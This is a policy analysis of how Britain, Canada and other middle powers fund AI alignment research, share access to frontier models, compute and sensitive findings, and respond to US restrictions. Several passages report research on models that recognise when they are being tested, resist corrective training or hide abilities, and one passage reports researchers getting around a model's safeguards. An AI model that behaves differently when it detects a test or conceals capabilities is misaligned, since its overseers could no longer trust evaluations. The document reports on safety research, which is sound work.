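The fund began with over £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, its founding partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, the charity Schmidt Sciences and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. By February 2026 the total had risen by £12 million. According to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international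 coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the increase, and the rest came from Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and others.

| Funder | Published contribution | Share of £27 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million | 21% |
| Canadian government | Up to C$1 million, about £550,000 | 2% |
| Australian government | No amount given | Unknown |
| British public bodies | No separate amount given | Unknown |
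| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in computing credits | Possibly not part of the total |
| Microsoft, Anthropic, charities and investors | No separate amounts given | Unknown |

Subtracting the OpenAI and Canadian money leaves about £21 million. British taxpayers probably supplied most of that, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it. Australia's share is even harder to estimate because its institute joined after applications had been submitted, and neither government seems to have published what it paid or whether it reserved the money for researchers in Australia.

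The sums are large for this field. Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest charitable funder, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder. The Alignment Project's first round was about three times that amount, although some of its grants last two years.

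### Canada's million dollars

According to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, part of the federal industry department, passes the money to CIFAR, a research organisation in Toronto, which then pays the researchers. The article describes this route even though its headline suggests that Canada sent the money to London. The pledge was "specifically" for Canadian research, according to Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, and all four grants that CIFAR announced on 19 February 2026 went to researchers at Canadian universities.

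Canada's part is matched funding, but the review is closer to a lead-agency procedure. Canadians applied through the British system, and British staff did the first sorting, though the rules let individual funders add their own scoring. A Canadian team had to write only one application and didn't need a British partner.

| Project | Lead | What it studies |
|---|---|---|
| Game-theoretic safety guarantees for advanced AI systems | Zhijing Jin, University of Toronto | How to prove limits on bad behaviour when several AI agents work together |
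| Sample-efficient online fine-tuning against resistant behaviors | Linglong Kong, University of Alberta | Whether corrective training works reliably on a model already in use |
| Scaling laws, data distributions, and learning dynamics | Yonatan Kahn, University of Toronto | How AI learns and generalises, using simulated particle physics data |
| A unified statistical framework for quantifying rare event risks for language models | Bei Jiang, University of Alberta | How to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary tests to detect |

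If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, a test of 10,000 requests would miss the fault 99 times out of 100. To be 95 percent sure that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million requests without a failure, and a person or program would have to grade every answer. Jiang plans to address this problem by adapting statistical methods for rare events from other fields to language models.

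Kahn's project is less directly tied to any particular safeguard. With ordinary text, nobody knows exactly what process produced the data, so it is hard to tell whether a model has learned that process or only something similar. In a physics simulation, the researcher sets the underlying parameters and can check whether the model has found them. Jin's work is the most obviously useful for policy, because companies increasingly run AI agents in groups, and a safeguard designed for one agent may fail when several cooperate.

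Brooks reports that each of the four projects receives C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The first year costs C$660,000 in total, which leaves C$340,000 of the C$1 million Canada pledged. That is enough to extend two projects. Extending all four would bring the total to C$1.32 million, so CIFAR will have to find more money or choose which projects to extend.

A Canadian grant is about £90,000, a fifth of the fund's average. It might pay for a postdoctoral researcher and part of a doctoral student's funding. The annual amount is close to what Canadian teams could get under the 2019 Canada-UK call, but that call paid for three years. A professor can recruit a good student much more easily by offering three years of funding than by offering one year and a possible extension.

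The four grants are part of a larger domestic programme, the Canadian AI Safety Institute Research Program at CIFAR, and brought its total to 16 projects. Davidson describes the programme as independently led. Its other subjects include synthetic evidence in court cases and inequality between languages. In March 2026 CIFAR announced more than C$1 million for another set of projects, on the social side of AI safety. Canada would evidently be paying for safety research even without the British fund. For these four teams, the coalition added outside review and expert advice from London. According to Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where Kong and Jiang are fellows, it also added specialised computing resources.

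### Which countries won, and whether any worked together

Announcements by funders and recipients place at least ten of the awards in three of the eight countries.

Canada has at least five grants, including CIFAR's four and one won by LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system it calls Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which advises on the fund's direction. The rules require assessors to consider conflicts of interest, but the coalition would do well to publish how it handled this one.

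The United States has at least four projects. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* reports further projects involving Ben Van Roy, Ramesh Johari and John Duchi. A fund led by one middle power and supported by two others is therefore paying some of the wealthiest universities in the world. That is reasonable if the aim is to solve alignment, since the results help everyone, but it does much less for research capacity outside the United States.

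The tenth award is in Germany. The British science ministry is paying for five researchers at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen to work full time for two years on how models detect that someone is testing them. The German government is not among the fund's listed contributors. Under matched funding, a German agency would have had to pay for this grant. Being able to fund the work without one is probably the clearest advantage of the British approach over an ordinary joint call.

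Researchers in any country could apply, and LawZero's award shows that Canadians could win outside CIFAR's four grants. One average-sized grant to LawZero would return more than four-fifths of Canada's pledge, so a finance ministry might ask why Canada should contribute at all. The best answer is that the pledge brought Canada into the coalition and guaranteed support for some Canadian teams in a competition where more than nine out of ten applicants failed. Australia may have had similar reasons, but it is hard to say what it got without a published amount or list of Australian projects.

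None of these ten awards was announced with leaders in two countries. The rules allow consortia, but the funders sign only with the lead applicant's institution, which must pay any foreign collaborators itself and bear the risk if they fail to deliver. University finance offices would rather avoid this arrangement. The unnamed colleagues on some projects may well include people abroad, and every team can draw on advice from London. But the fund mostly connects researchers to the British institute, so a Canadian team and a German one could both hold grants without having any contact with each other.

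This is a pity, because some of them should. Jiang wants to measure very rare failures, and the Tübingen team studies models that recognise a test. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would make Jiang's estimates far too optimistic. Visits between the two groups would cost a few thousand pounds, about the size of Austria's travel grants and little compared with the research grants.

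### The price of a British-led fund

The British institute chose the research priorities, sorted the applications and supplied the sponsors. Canadian applicants worked from the same agenda, and CIFAR (2025) invited proposals in fields ranging from cryptography and game theory to cognitive science. British officials hold this influence through their staff rather than the outside advisers. The AI Security Institute lists seven advisers, none of them at an Australian institution. Five work at American universities or research organisations, one at Google DeepMind and one, Bengio, in Montreal.

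Canada seems to lose little by this, because the priorities are broad and the underlying problems are the same everywhere. A country with a more particular need, such as safeguards that work in its own languages, would have to persuade London or pay for the research at home. Canada funds such research through CIFAR's own projects.

Company money is a more serious worry because the British institute that runs the fund also tests OpenAI's models. OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about twelve projects at the average grant. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) linked the donations to questions about digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it depends on.

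OpenAI is unlikely to have shaped the first call, which closed five months before the company's contribution became public. The danger would be greater in a later round, when officials would know they might lose a fifth of the budget if they picked a subject the company disliked. The rules on results are also loose. Restrictions on publication depend on the funder and the project, and the fund can use whatever its grantees invent without paying royalties and pass that right on to others. A simple protection would be to let companies pay into the fund without letting them help score proposals or delay papers.

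The grant terms are also poorly suited to building capacity. The institute recommended only four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the others, although the Tübingen grant shows it could be flexible. Grants can pay doctoral students for work on the project but are not meant to cover a whole doctorate. Training is not an eligible cost, because the institute expects teams to have the necessary skills already. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends. Payment normally comes monthly in arrears, which is easier for a large university to manage than for a small non-profit. These conditions are sensible for buying research quickly from experts, but they don't meet the needs of a country that has few experts and must train more.

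The computing credits are probably the most useful extra. Split evenly, the £5 million in credits would give each project about £83,000, nearly as much as a Canadian team's cash grant. Teams doing mathematical proofs will need few credits, leaving more for teams that run large experiments.

### No second round in 2026

In February 2026 the British government promised a second round of the Alignment Project that summer, and in March the UK AI Security Institute still expected to reopen applications. By August the institute had dropped the plan for 2026, though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. It does not seem to have explained the change.

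Staff losses may have contributed. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that in June researchers from the institute's alignment team joined with Timaeus, an alignment research organisation, to found a non-profit called Sequent. Irving leads the non-profit, which has since changed its name to Resolution and planned a large office in Berkeley, California. The researchers who left the institute came from the team that ran the Alignment Project, so some grantees may also have lost the sponsor they were supposed to speak to every month. A fund that other governments join for one institute's expertise is vulnerable when the experts leave, and neither Canada nor Australia has a comparable team to take over.

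It is too early to judge the research. Neither CIFAR nor the British institute seems to have published collected results. If the Canadian projects began when CIFAR announced them, their first year ends in February 2027. CIFAR will have to decide on second-year money at about that time, probably before most of the teams have finished a paper.

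## Access to frontier models, computing power and secret findings

A Canadian researcher with a grant from the Alignment Project can get advice from London and perhaps some computing credits, but the companies that own the newest models still decide who may examine them before release. Two middle powers can't change that by signing an agreement with each other. In 2026 the American government also began to influence who sees these models. The two countries may be short of computing power as well, and some of what their institutes learn is too dangerous to send to a partner by ordinary email.

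### How Britain gets early access

No British law requires a developer to submit a model for testing. The leading laboratories have voluntarily let the UK AI Security Institute test models before release (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The government also declines to say which models it has seen. In January 2026, a parliamentarian mentioned that Google DeepMind had provided Gemini 3 early and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same. The minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

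The access can be extensive. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute versions without the usual refusals and let it read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for safety, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The testers found more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its products, its training and the enforcement of its rules. The company benefits too, because it gets skilled testing that it might struggle to buy. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) reports tests of OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

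An ordinary customer can measure some of a frontier model's abilities but not others. Anthropic offers one model in two versions: Claude Fable 5.2 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards, for vetted organisations only. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable and Mythos scored 74.6 and 75.3 percent respectively on a benchmark of scientific tasks, so a university team with a normal account would miss very little. For hacking tasks, Anthropic gives only the Mythos score because Fable's safeguards block some of the work, so a team with access only to Fable would mostly be measuring the safeguards.

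### Which other governments have access

The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has the widest publicly disclosed access to frontier models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let it examine their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had already done, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Anthropic has since promised to have its technical staff work alongside government evaluators and to supply computing power for the evaluations.

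No other middle power seems to have announced access comparable to Britain's. According to a comparison by Japan's institute, Japan AISI, the British institute has privileged access to leading models and priority access to computing power. Britain's initial funding was also roughly fifty times the 380 million yen that Japan's institute received in one supplementary budget.

Canada and Japan do have access to a powerful American model, but they use it to find flaws in their own software. In June 2026 Anthropic expanded access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding such flaws, from about 50 organisations to roughly 200. Canada's place went to its national cybersecurity agency, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*. The Japanese government and some of the country's financial institutions gained access at about the same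 time, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). These users may learn a good deal about the model, but they have no role in deciding whether it is safe to release.

Canada's AI safety institute has less to work with. In April 2026 Canada's AI minister announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols", according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. Company procedures help testers check how a developer handles risk, but testers can't run experiments on them. The institute also has a memorandum with Cohere, the Toronto developer, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*.

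The Cohere memorandum suggests that two middle powers could arrange pre-release access to models themselves. Canada could ask Cohere, and France could ask Mistral AI, to admit testers from both countries. The companies compete for customers and would want firm guarantees of confidentiality. But even on models behind the frontier, the testers would practise working to a developer's deadline, which they can't do with a model that is already public.

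### What Britain can pass on

The British institute's contracts with the developers are not public, so outsiders cannot say exactly what it is allowed to share with a partner. The institute mentioned shared model access when it announced its 2024 American partnership, but the UK government did not mention it when announcing the 2026 pact with Australia.

Test code is probably the easiest thing to share, because the institute wrote it. General findings are almost as easy. In December 2025 the institute published trends from tests of more than 30 models, mostly as combined results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Combined results show a partner how quickly a risk is growing without exposing any one company. Details of an unrepaired flaw in an unreleased model are harder to share, because the institute would almost certainly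 need the developer's consent before sending them to Ottawa or Tokyo.

A partner could instead send its test to London. If South Korea's institute wrote a set of Korean-language tasks on fraud, the British team could run them on a closed model and return the scores, so South Korea would not need access to the model. But it would depend on the British team having spare time and the developer giving permission. Korean staff would also learn less than if they ran the test themselves.

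Direct access for a partner's staff would need agreed security rules. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the defence think tank RUSI, proposes a table called the Access–Risk Matrix, meant to help developers and testers identify the security risks of outside access, including theft of intellectual property and tampering with the model. Under such rules, a developer might let a Japanese evaluator question a model on monitored premises in London but refuse to send any part of it to Tokyo.

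### Working on open-weight models

Researchers can study an open-weight model without asking permission. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. The US government's review of new models applies only to closed ones, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Once a team has downloaded the weights, a company or government cannot easily take them back, which matters for a project that has to repeat the same measurement for three years.

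On some tasks, open-weight models perform as well as closed ones, or nearly as well. When researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find several software vulnerabilities, Anthropic gave the same problems to other models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing that the incident was minor, and one set of vulnerabilities can't show that two models are equally capable in general.

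A sensible plan for two countries is to develop a method on open models and then check it on a closed one. Suppose a Canadian and a Korean team want to detect when a model recognises that it is being tested. They could try their detector on three open models released a year apart. If it works equally well on all three, there is some reason to expect it to work on a newer closed model. If its accuracy falls from 90 to 80 to 60 percent, the teams learn that the method is failing as models improve before they ask anyone for access.

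Using Chinese models has its own risks. A team that runs the weights on its own computers doesn't send any data to China, but the developer could have trained the model to behave in ways that are hard to detect. Searching for such behaviour is useful safety research. The greater risk is that Chinese companies could stop publishing their best models, and neither Canada nor South Korea could do much about it.

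### Computing power

Several middle powers have large public supercomputers. In 2025 Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol had 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, and Japan's ABCI 3.0 had 6,128. France had added 1,456 to its Jean Zay supercomputer, and Germany's JUPITER had about 24,000. Canada's public machines were smaller, with hundreds of chips each, and its government had announced a C$2 billion programme to expand capacity. The chips differ, so these counts are only a rough guide to computing power. Safety teams share the machines with climate scientists, biologists and many others, so the number of hours the partners in a joint project can book matters more than the size of the machine.

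Testing a finished model needs very little of this capacity. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which is less than the memory of 16 of Isambard-AI's chips. Running the model on those chips for a week uses about 2,700 chip-hours, or 0.3 percent of the machine's weekly capacity.

Training takes more computing power, and the amount rises quickly with model size. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the model's parameters times the tokens in its training data. A small model with 7 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens therefore needs about 2 × 10²² operations. That takes nearly 15,000 chip-hours if each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Comparing filtered with unfiltered training data requires two such models, which would occupy all of Isambard-AI for five to six hours. A model at California's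 threshold of 10²⁶ operations would occupy it for almost a year and a half.

Researchers who work on closed models need money rather than chip-hours. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, so an agent that uses 5 million tokens on a task costs between $40 and $200. Running 100 tasks ten times each would cost $40,000 to $200,000 before any discounts, and the upper figure is more than a Canadian team receives from the Alignment Project in a year. Reducing the agent's token budget to save money can distort the results. In July 2026 the British institute warned that cheap tests may understate cyber risks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

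Computing power is still the easiest of the shortages to fix by agreement, because a government that owns a machine can give a partner time on it, as Britain promised to do for Canada in 2024. The partners need a developer's consent only if the project uses that developer's model.

### Five Eyes and the countries outside it

Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, grew out of a 1946 British-American agreement on intercepted communications. Its members have cleared staff, secure networks and compatible rules for classified material. The renewed partnership between Britain and Canada includes sharing through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the Cabinet Office. A British tester who found that a new model could plan an attack on a power grid could therefore send the details to cleared colleagues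 in Ottawa over a system that both governments already trust.

Intelligence partners normally keep control of what they supply. If a British finding drew on American intelligence, Britain would need American consent before showing it to France. Sharing findings through intelligence channels therefore makes cooperation easier among these partners but can make it harder with other countries.

Half of the eight agreements between middle powers' institutes link two Five Eyes members. France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea are outside the alliance. They can sign separate treaties on classified information, as South Korea has with Canada for military and defence material and Japan has with Britain and France. Such a treaty protects what a government chooses to send but doesn't oblige the government to send anything. It may not help much if the people who need the information lack clearance, which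 is likely at an institute in a university, like Singapore's.

Testing a model on a company's computers can also expose secret test questions to the company. By default, Anthropic keeps what users send to Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse. If Britain and Japan tested such a model with secret questions about pathogens, the company would hold a copy. The two governments could negotiate an exemption or use the questions only on open-weight models that they run themselves.

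Many projects can avoid classified material. A team testing a method for detecting whether a model hides its abilities can use the chemistry of dyes rather than nerve agents. The study would show whether the method works, and a government with security-cleared staff could later repeat it on nerve agents.

### Export controls and research security

Research security rules are meant to stop partnerships from leaking sensitive knowledge. Academics usually have to consider whether others could misuse their results and whether a partner has military links. They may also have to check names against sanctions lists and technologies against export-control lists. Each side of a joint project does this under its own national rules, so a Canadian-Japanese project needs approval under both systems before it can start.

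Most published information and basic research are exempt from export controls, so a public set of safety tests for an open-weight model should raise few licensing problems. Sharing an unpublished tool that breaks into computer networks might require a licence, even between close allies, and the partners should check this before they hire anyone.

American export controls can disrupt a project with no American members. On 12 June 2026, after learning of the Amazon researchers' work, the US government barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. A Canadian-Korean team in the middle of an experiment on Fable 5 would have lost nearly three weeks, and a Korean colleague at an American university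 would also have lost access.

The episode might also make a joint team hesitate to report a flaw if doing so could end its project. Finding ways around safeguards is a normal part of safety researchers' work, and in June a report of that kind led to the loss of the model. It would help to agree with the developer beforehand on who learns of a flaw and in what order, and to keep an open-weight model ready as a replacement.

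### What even rivals could share

If the United States and China can safely work together on a topic, Canada and Japan presumably can as well. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers, for four areas of research, whether joint work would make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up or pull ahead, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software. The last column of the table extends this reasoning to two friendly middle powers.

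| Area | Main risks between rivals | Risks between friendly middle powers |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying claims about AI systems | Inspectors learn about secret hardware, or a partner builds in a way to cheat | Mostly the trade secrets of chip makers and developers |
| Common protocols and good practice | A country shapes the rules to favour its own companies | Much the same, though usually milder |
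| Shared software and computers | A partner misuses the machines or tampers with them | Mainly ordinary computer security |
| Evaluations | Methods reveal how to get dangerous abilities out of a model | Still serious for weapons and hacking, slight for bias or languages |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas for rivals, but they don't advise against the other two areas they consider. They cite the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and both countries gained from fewer accidents. Rivals already do some AI safety research together. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers.

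Bucknall and colleagues base their ratings on argument rather than measurement, and they leave the benefits of cooperation for later work. That omission matters most for protocols, where partners write down what everybody already knows. This is safe because it reveals nothing new, but the partners may therefore learn little from it.

Friendly relations between two countries remove some of the risks of joint research, but not all. Canada has little reason to fear that Japan will use a joint project to overtake it, or that Japanese colleagues will sabotage a shared computer. Shared computers are therefore a much better project for friendly countries than for rivals. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an international research cluster could also be used to test methods for verifying how others use their chips, and two middle powers could do this on a small scale. But anyone can use a published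 method for drawing out a model's full abilities, however well the two countries that developed it get on. Sensitive information also remains a problem, because much of it belongs to a company or to another government. Evaluations of weapons and hacking skills are still the hardest subject to share.

### Decisions made in Washington

In 2025 the Trump administration mostly wanted American companies to move fast, and foreign testers attracted little attention. In May 2026 the administration expanded its own testing, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes as a sharp change. That same month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Japan's finance minister that Japan would get Mythos within two weeks, according to *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*. The news came from a member of the American cabinet even though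 Mythos is a private company's product.

An executive order in June set out a voluntary process in which developers would show the government new models 30 days before a wider release. OpenAI executives said later that month that no such process existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. By then the White House had asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request before a launch. By August, organisations on Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of trusted partners also needed the administration's approval, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House called participation voluntary, but people familiar with the matter disputed this.

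Britain lost some of its access in September. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, in IT Pro, reports that Anthropic released the model on 1 September without giving it to the British institute, which it had never left out before. But at about the same time, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. According to news reports on 24 September, the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from Britain until American officials had tested them. A senior official explained that "they're American companies" and that US systems had to be secure first.

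On paper, this only put Britain second in the queue. But Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna, two days before the news broke. A tester who has to wait for another government can easily miss the period before release, when a developer can still fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. Canada could not have helped, because it had no comparable access to offer.

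According to The Straits Times, the Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the request. The December tests of OpenAI's models show that the British institute again had deep access to at least one company's work. Britain lost only a few weeks, but the terms changed twice in that time without any change to its agreements.

### How much leverage middle powers have

Some analysts think middle powers are less helpless than this suggests. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that they are stronger together. Their most obvious source of leverage is their markets, since developers want customers in London, Toronto and Tokyo. Britain's AI minister defended voluntary testing in August 2026 but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).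 The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models. If Britain required a test before sale, a company facing a White House request to withhold its model would have to weigh that request against losing British customers.

A developer could respond by launching later in Britain or not at all, and Washington might retaliate with trade measures. A threat to delay is less credible when the market is large, so a common EU rule would give regulators more leverage than a rule in Britain or Canada alone. If two countries accepted each other's test results, compliance would cost the company less and their combined market would be harder to ignore. Britain and Canada plan to work on security standards that each could recognise, but these are not requirements for access.

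Diplomacy has produced little visible change so far. On 18 September Canada's AI minister convened ministers from like-minded countries to discuss AI safety, and three days later Prime Minister Mark Carney signed a call at the United Nations for control of frontier models. The White House's request became public that same week. British lobbying may have contributed to the request's reversal, but the companies may also have asked for it, or American officials may have finished their own tests. The published accounts don't establish why it was reversed.

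Expertise is probably a better source of leverage for two countries that can't threaten to close a large market. Companies have given the British institute access to their models partly because it finds flaws they want to fix. Canada and South Korea could build a team that is unusually good at testing AI agents in French and Korean, starting with open-weight models, and then offer its services to a developer. The company could refuse, or the US government could object, but the two countries would keep the team and its methods.

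## The arguments for and against the bilateral route, with a costed example

A joint Canadian-Korean testing team would take money and scarce specialists away from other work in both countries. Some critics doubt that middle powers should try to influence frontier AI at all, and others would rather they acted in larger groups. The partnership is easier to justify if the two governments want research that helps them defend themselves than if they want to change what American companies do.

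### Leicht's objection

Anton Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that safety advocates outside the United States and China have mostly tried to shape how those two countries develop AI, and that this doesn't work. Leicht's main example is the EU's AI Act, whose enforcement has been delayed several times. Leicht expects any developer that finds a rule too burdensome to ask the American government for help. Earlier technology laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, took hold because mid-level officials settled them before politicians paid much attention, but AI is now too prominent for that.

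Leicht also thinks these attempts do harm. In the United States, they let opponents portray AI safety as a European import. In middle powers, they make advocates look willing to use up their own country's influence on a global cause. Leicht would prefer advocates there to work on defences against misuse and on protecting their countries' economies as American companies take over work that people do now.

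Events since then mostly support Leicht's view of American power. In September 2026 the White House delayed British testing of new models just by asking two companies to hold them back. But Leicht criticises regulation, treaties and lobbying, and most joint research isn't meant to constrain anyone. A Canadian and a Korean team can test an open-weight model in French and Korean without any concession from Washington. Leicht's argument is also consistent with influencing development by finding flaws that a company wants to fix, as British testers did for OpenAI.

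Leicht's preferred agenda would suit a bilateral agreement well. Canada and South Korea could study how to screen orders for synthetic DNA or repair software flaws faster, and both would benefit at home whatever American companies did. A finance ministry is more likely to fund that work than an attempt to influence companies in California. The critique is harder to answer on staffing. If a country has 30 full-time safety researchers and assigns five to verifying a treaty that nobody has signed, it loses a sixth of its capacity for more immediate work. Assigning one or two would be a reasonable risk.

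Leicht has since become more ambitious. In February 2026, Leicht and Ball wrote in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers could compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. According to Reed's write-up of a later podcast interview, Leicht thinks allied democracies should build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. That would solve the problem of access, since the allies would own the models. But even if ten countries shared the bill equally, each would pay $12.5 billion a year. A joint research programme is worth considering partly because it costs much less.

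### Finding problems without the power to fix them

A survey of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues raises a different difficulty. Governments had built bodies that could observe models, but almost none of these bodies had the power to act on what they found. The survey covered provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

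If two such bodies test a model together, they will probably measure it better, but they still can't make the developer change anything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that even the UK AI Security Institute relies on companies' goodwill. They also credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and with writing evaluation tools that safety non-profits around the world now use. Canada or Japan can use those tools too, even if Britain loses its early access to models.

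The missing authority has to come from domestic law. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close many of the gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement. Two countries could also act together. For example, Canada and Australia could each require any company that sells a general-purpose model to the government to respond within 30 days to flaws that either country's institute finds. A purchasing rule applies only to companies that want government contracts, so it should be easier to pass than a law covering the whole market.

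The effect of such a rule depends on what it requires. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views of the EU's rules. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and simply give European customers more documents. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and separate versions cost so much that the European standard becomes the global one. A duty to respond to findings would mostly produce documents, while a duty to repair flaws would require changes to the model. But the company might prefer to leave two medium-sized markets rather than make those changes.

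### Proposals for joint action

Interest in cooperation grew during 2026 as the American government began to restrict access to new models. Reuters reported in April that Britain planned to work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), published in July, advised Britain to "pool what you can". It proposed that Britain build enough computing capacity to run its most important AI services and commit any surplus to start-ups, universities and technology shared with other middle powers. In August, Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) recommended "coalitions of the willing" on different issues.

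Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), which followed in October, argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. Britain is the obvious candidate because its institute has the most staff and the most partners. But the record since April is mixed. The renewed partnership with Canada mentions only "exploring staff exchanges", and Britain does not seem to have signed an institute-to-institute AI safety agreement with France or Germany. To coordinate the others, Britain will have to assign staff as well as ministers to the task.

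A coalition of middle powers can't settle every question. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain should use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, but that this requires the United States and China. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that binding global coordination is close to impossible until a crisis makes inaction too damaging, though it allows for limited cooperation in narrow fields.

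Wilkinson and colleagues' study of past crises nevertheless gives a good reason for joint research. They examined the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and concluded that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions and technical expertise. If evaluators in Ottawa and Seoul had already tested models together, they could compare findings within hours of a serious incident. However, nobody can check this benefit in advance, and the institutes lose contacts as people change jobs. They would need to rehearse an emergency every year or so to know whether the arrangement still worked.

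Proposals for pooling also differ in how much they concern safety. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four strategies: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing capacity with other countries, and hedging between suppliers. For the sharing strategy, it recommends research consortiums that pool talent and computing power. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea concentrate on robots and industrial AI, especially in hospitals, power grids and railways, and buy from one another. Safety research is a minor part of that plan, although buyers in those sectors would need reliable tests. Brookings puts the cost at several hundred billion dollars and acknowledges that the likely European and national sources can provide only tens of billions.

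Two RUSI commentaries propose a specific pair, Britain and Canada. RUSI's *Collaborative AI Governance*, from 2024, covers data protection, cybersecurity, start-ups, education and health. It is so broad that a ministry would struggle to know where to start. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from 2026, is more practical. It proposes a partnership to speed up the use of AI in both countries' economies and armed forces, with five parts:

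- a jointly funded programme for putting defence AI into use
- shared purchasing, standards and verification
- joint testing by the two countries' AI safety bodies
- shared sites for military trials and war games
- staff exchanges, with a new bilateral visa

The visa may be the most useful idea for safety research, because it would make short secondments easier to arrange. Joint testing is also sensible, and RUSI cites the Alignment Project as an early demonstration. But a partnership meant to deploy AI quickly would pressure its own testers to approve systems. Defence projects would also make more of the results secret. Britain and Canada could avoid both problems by giving the testing team a separate budget and the right to publish its work on civilian models.

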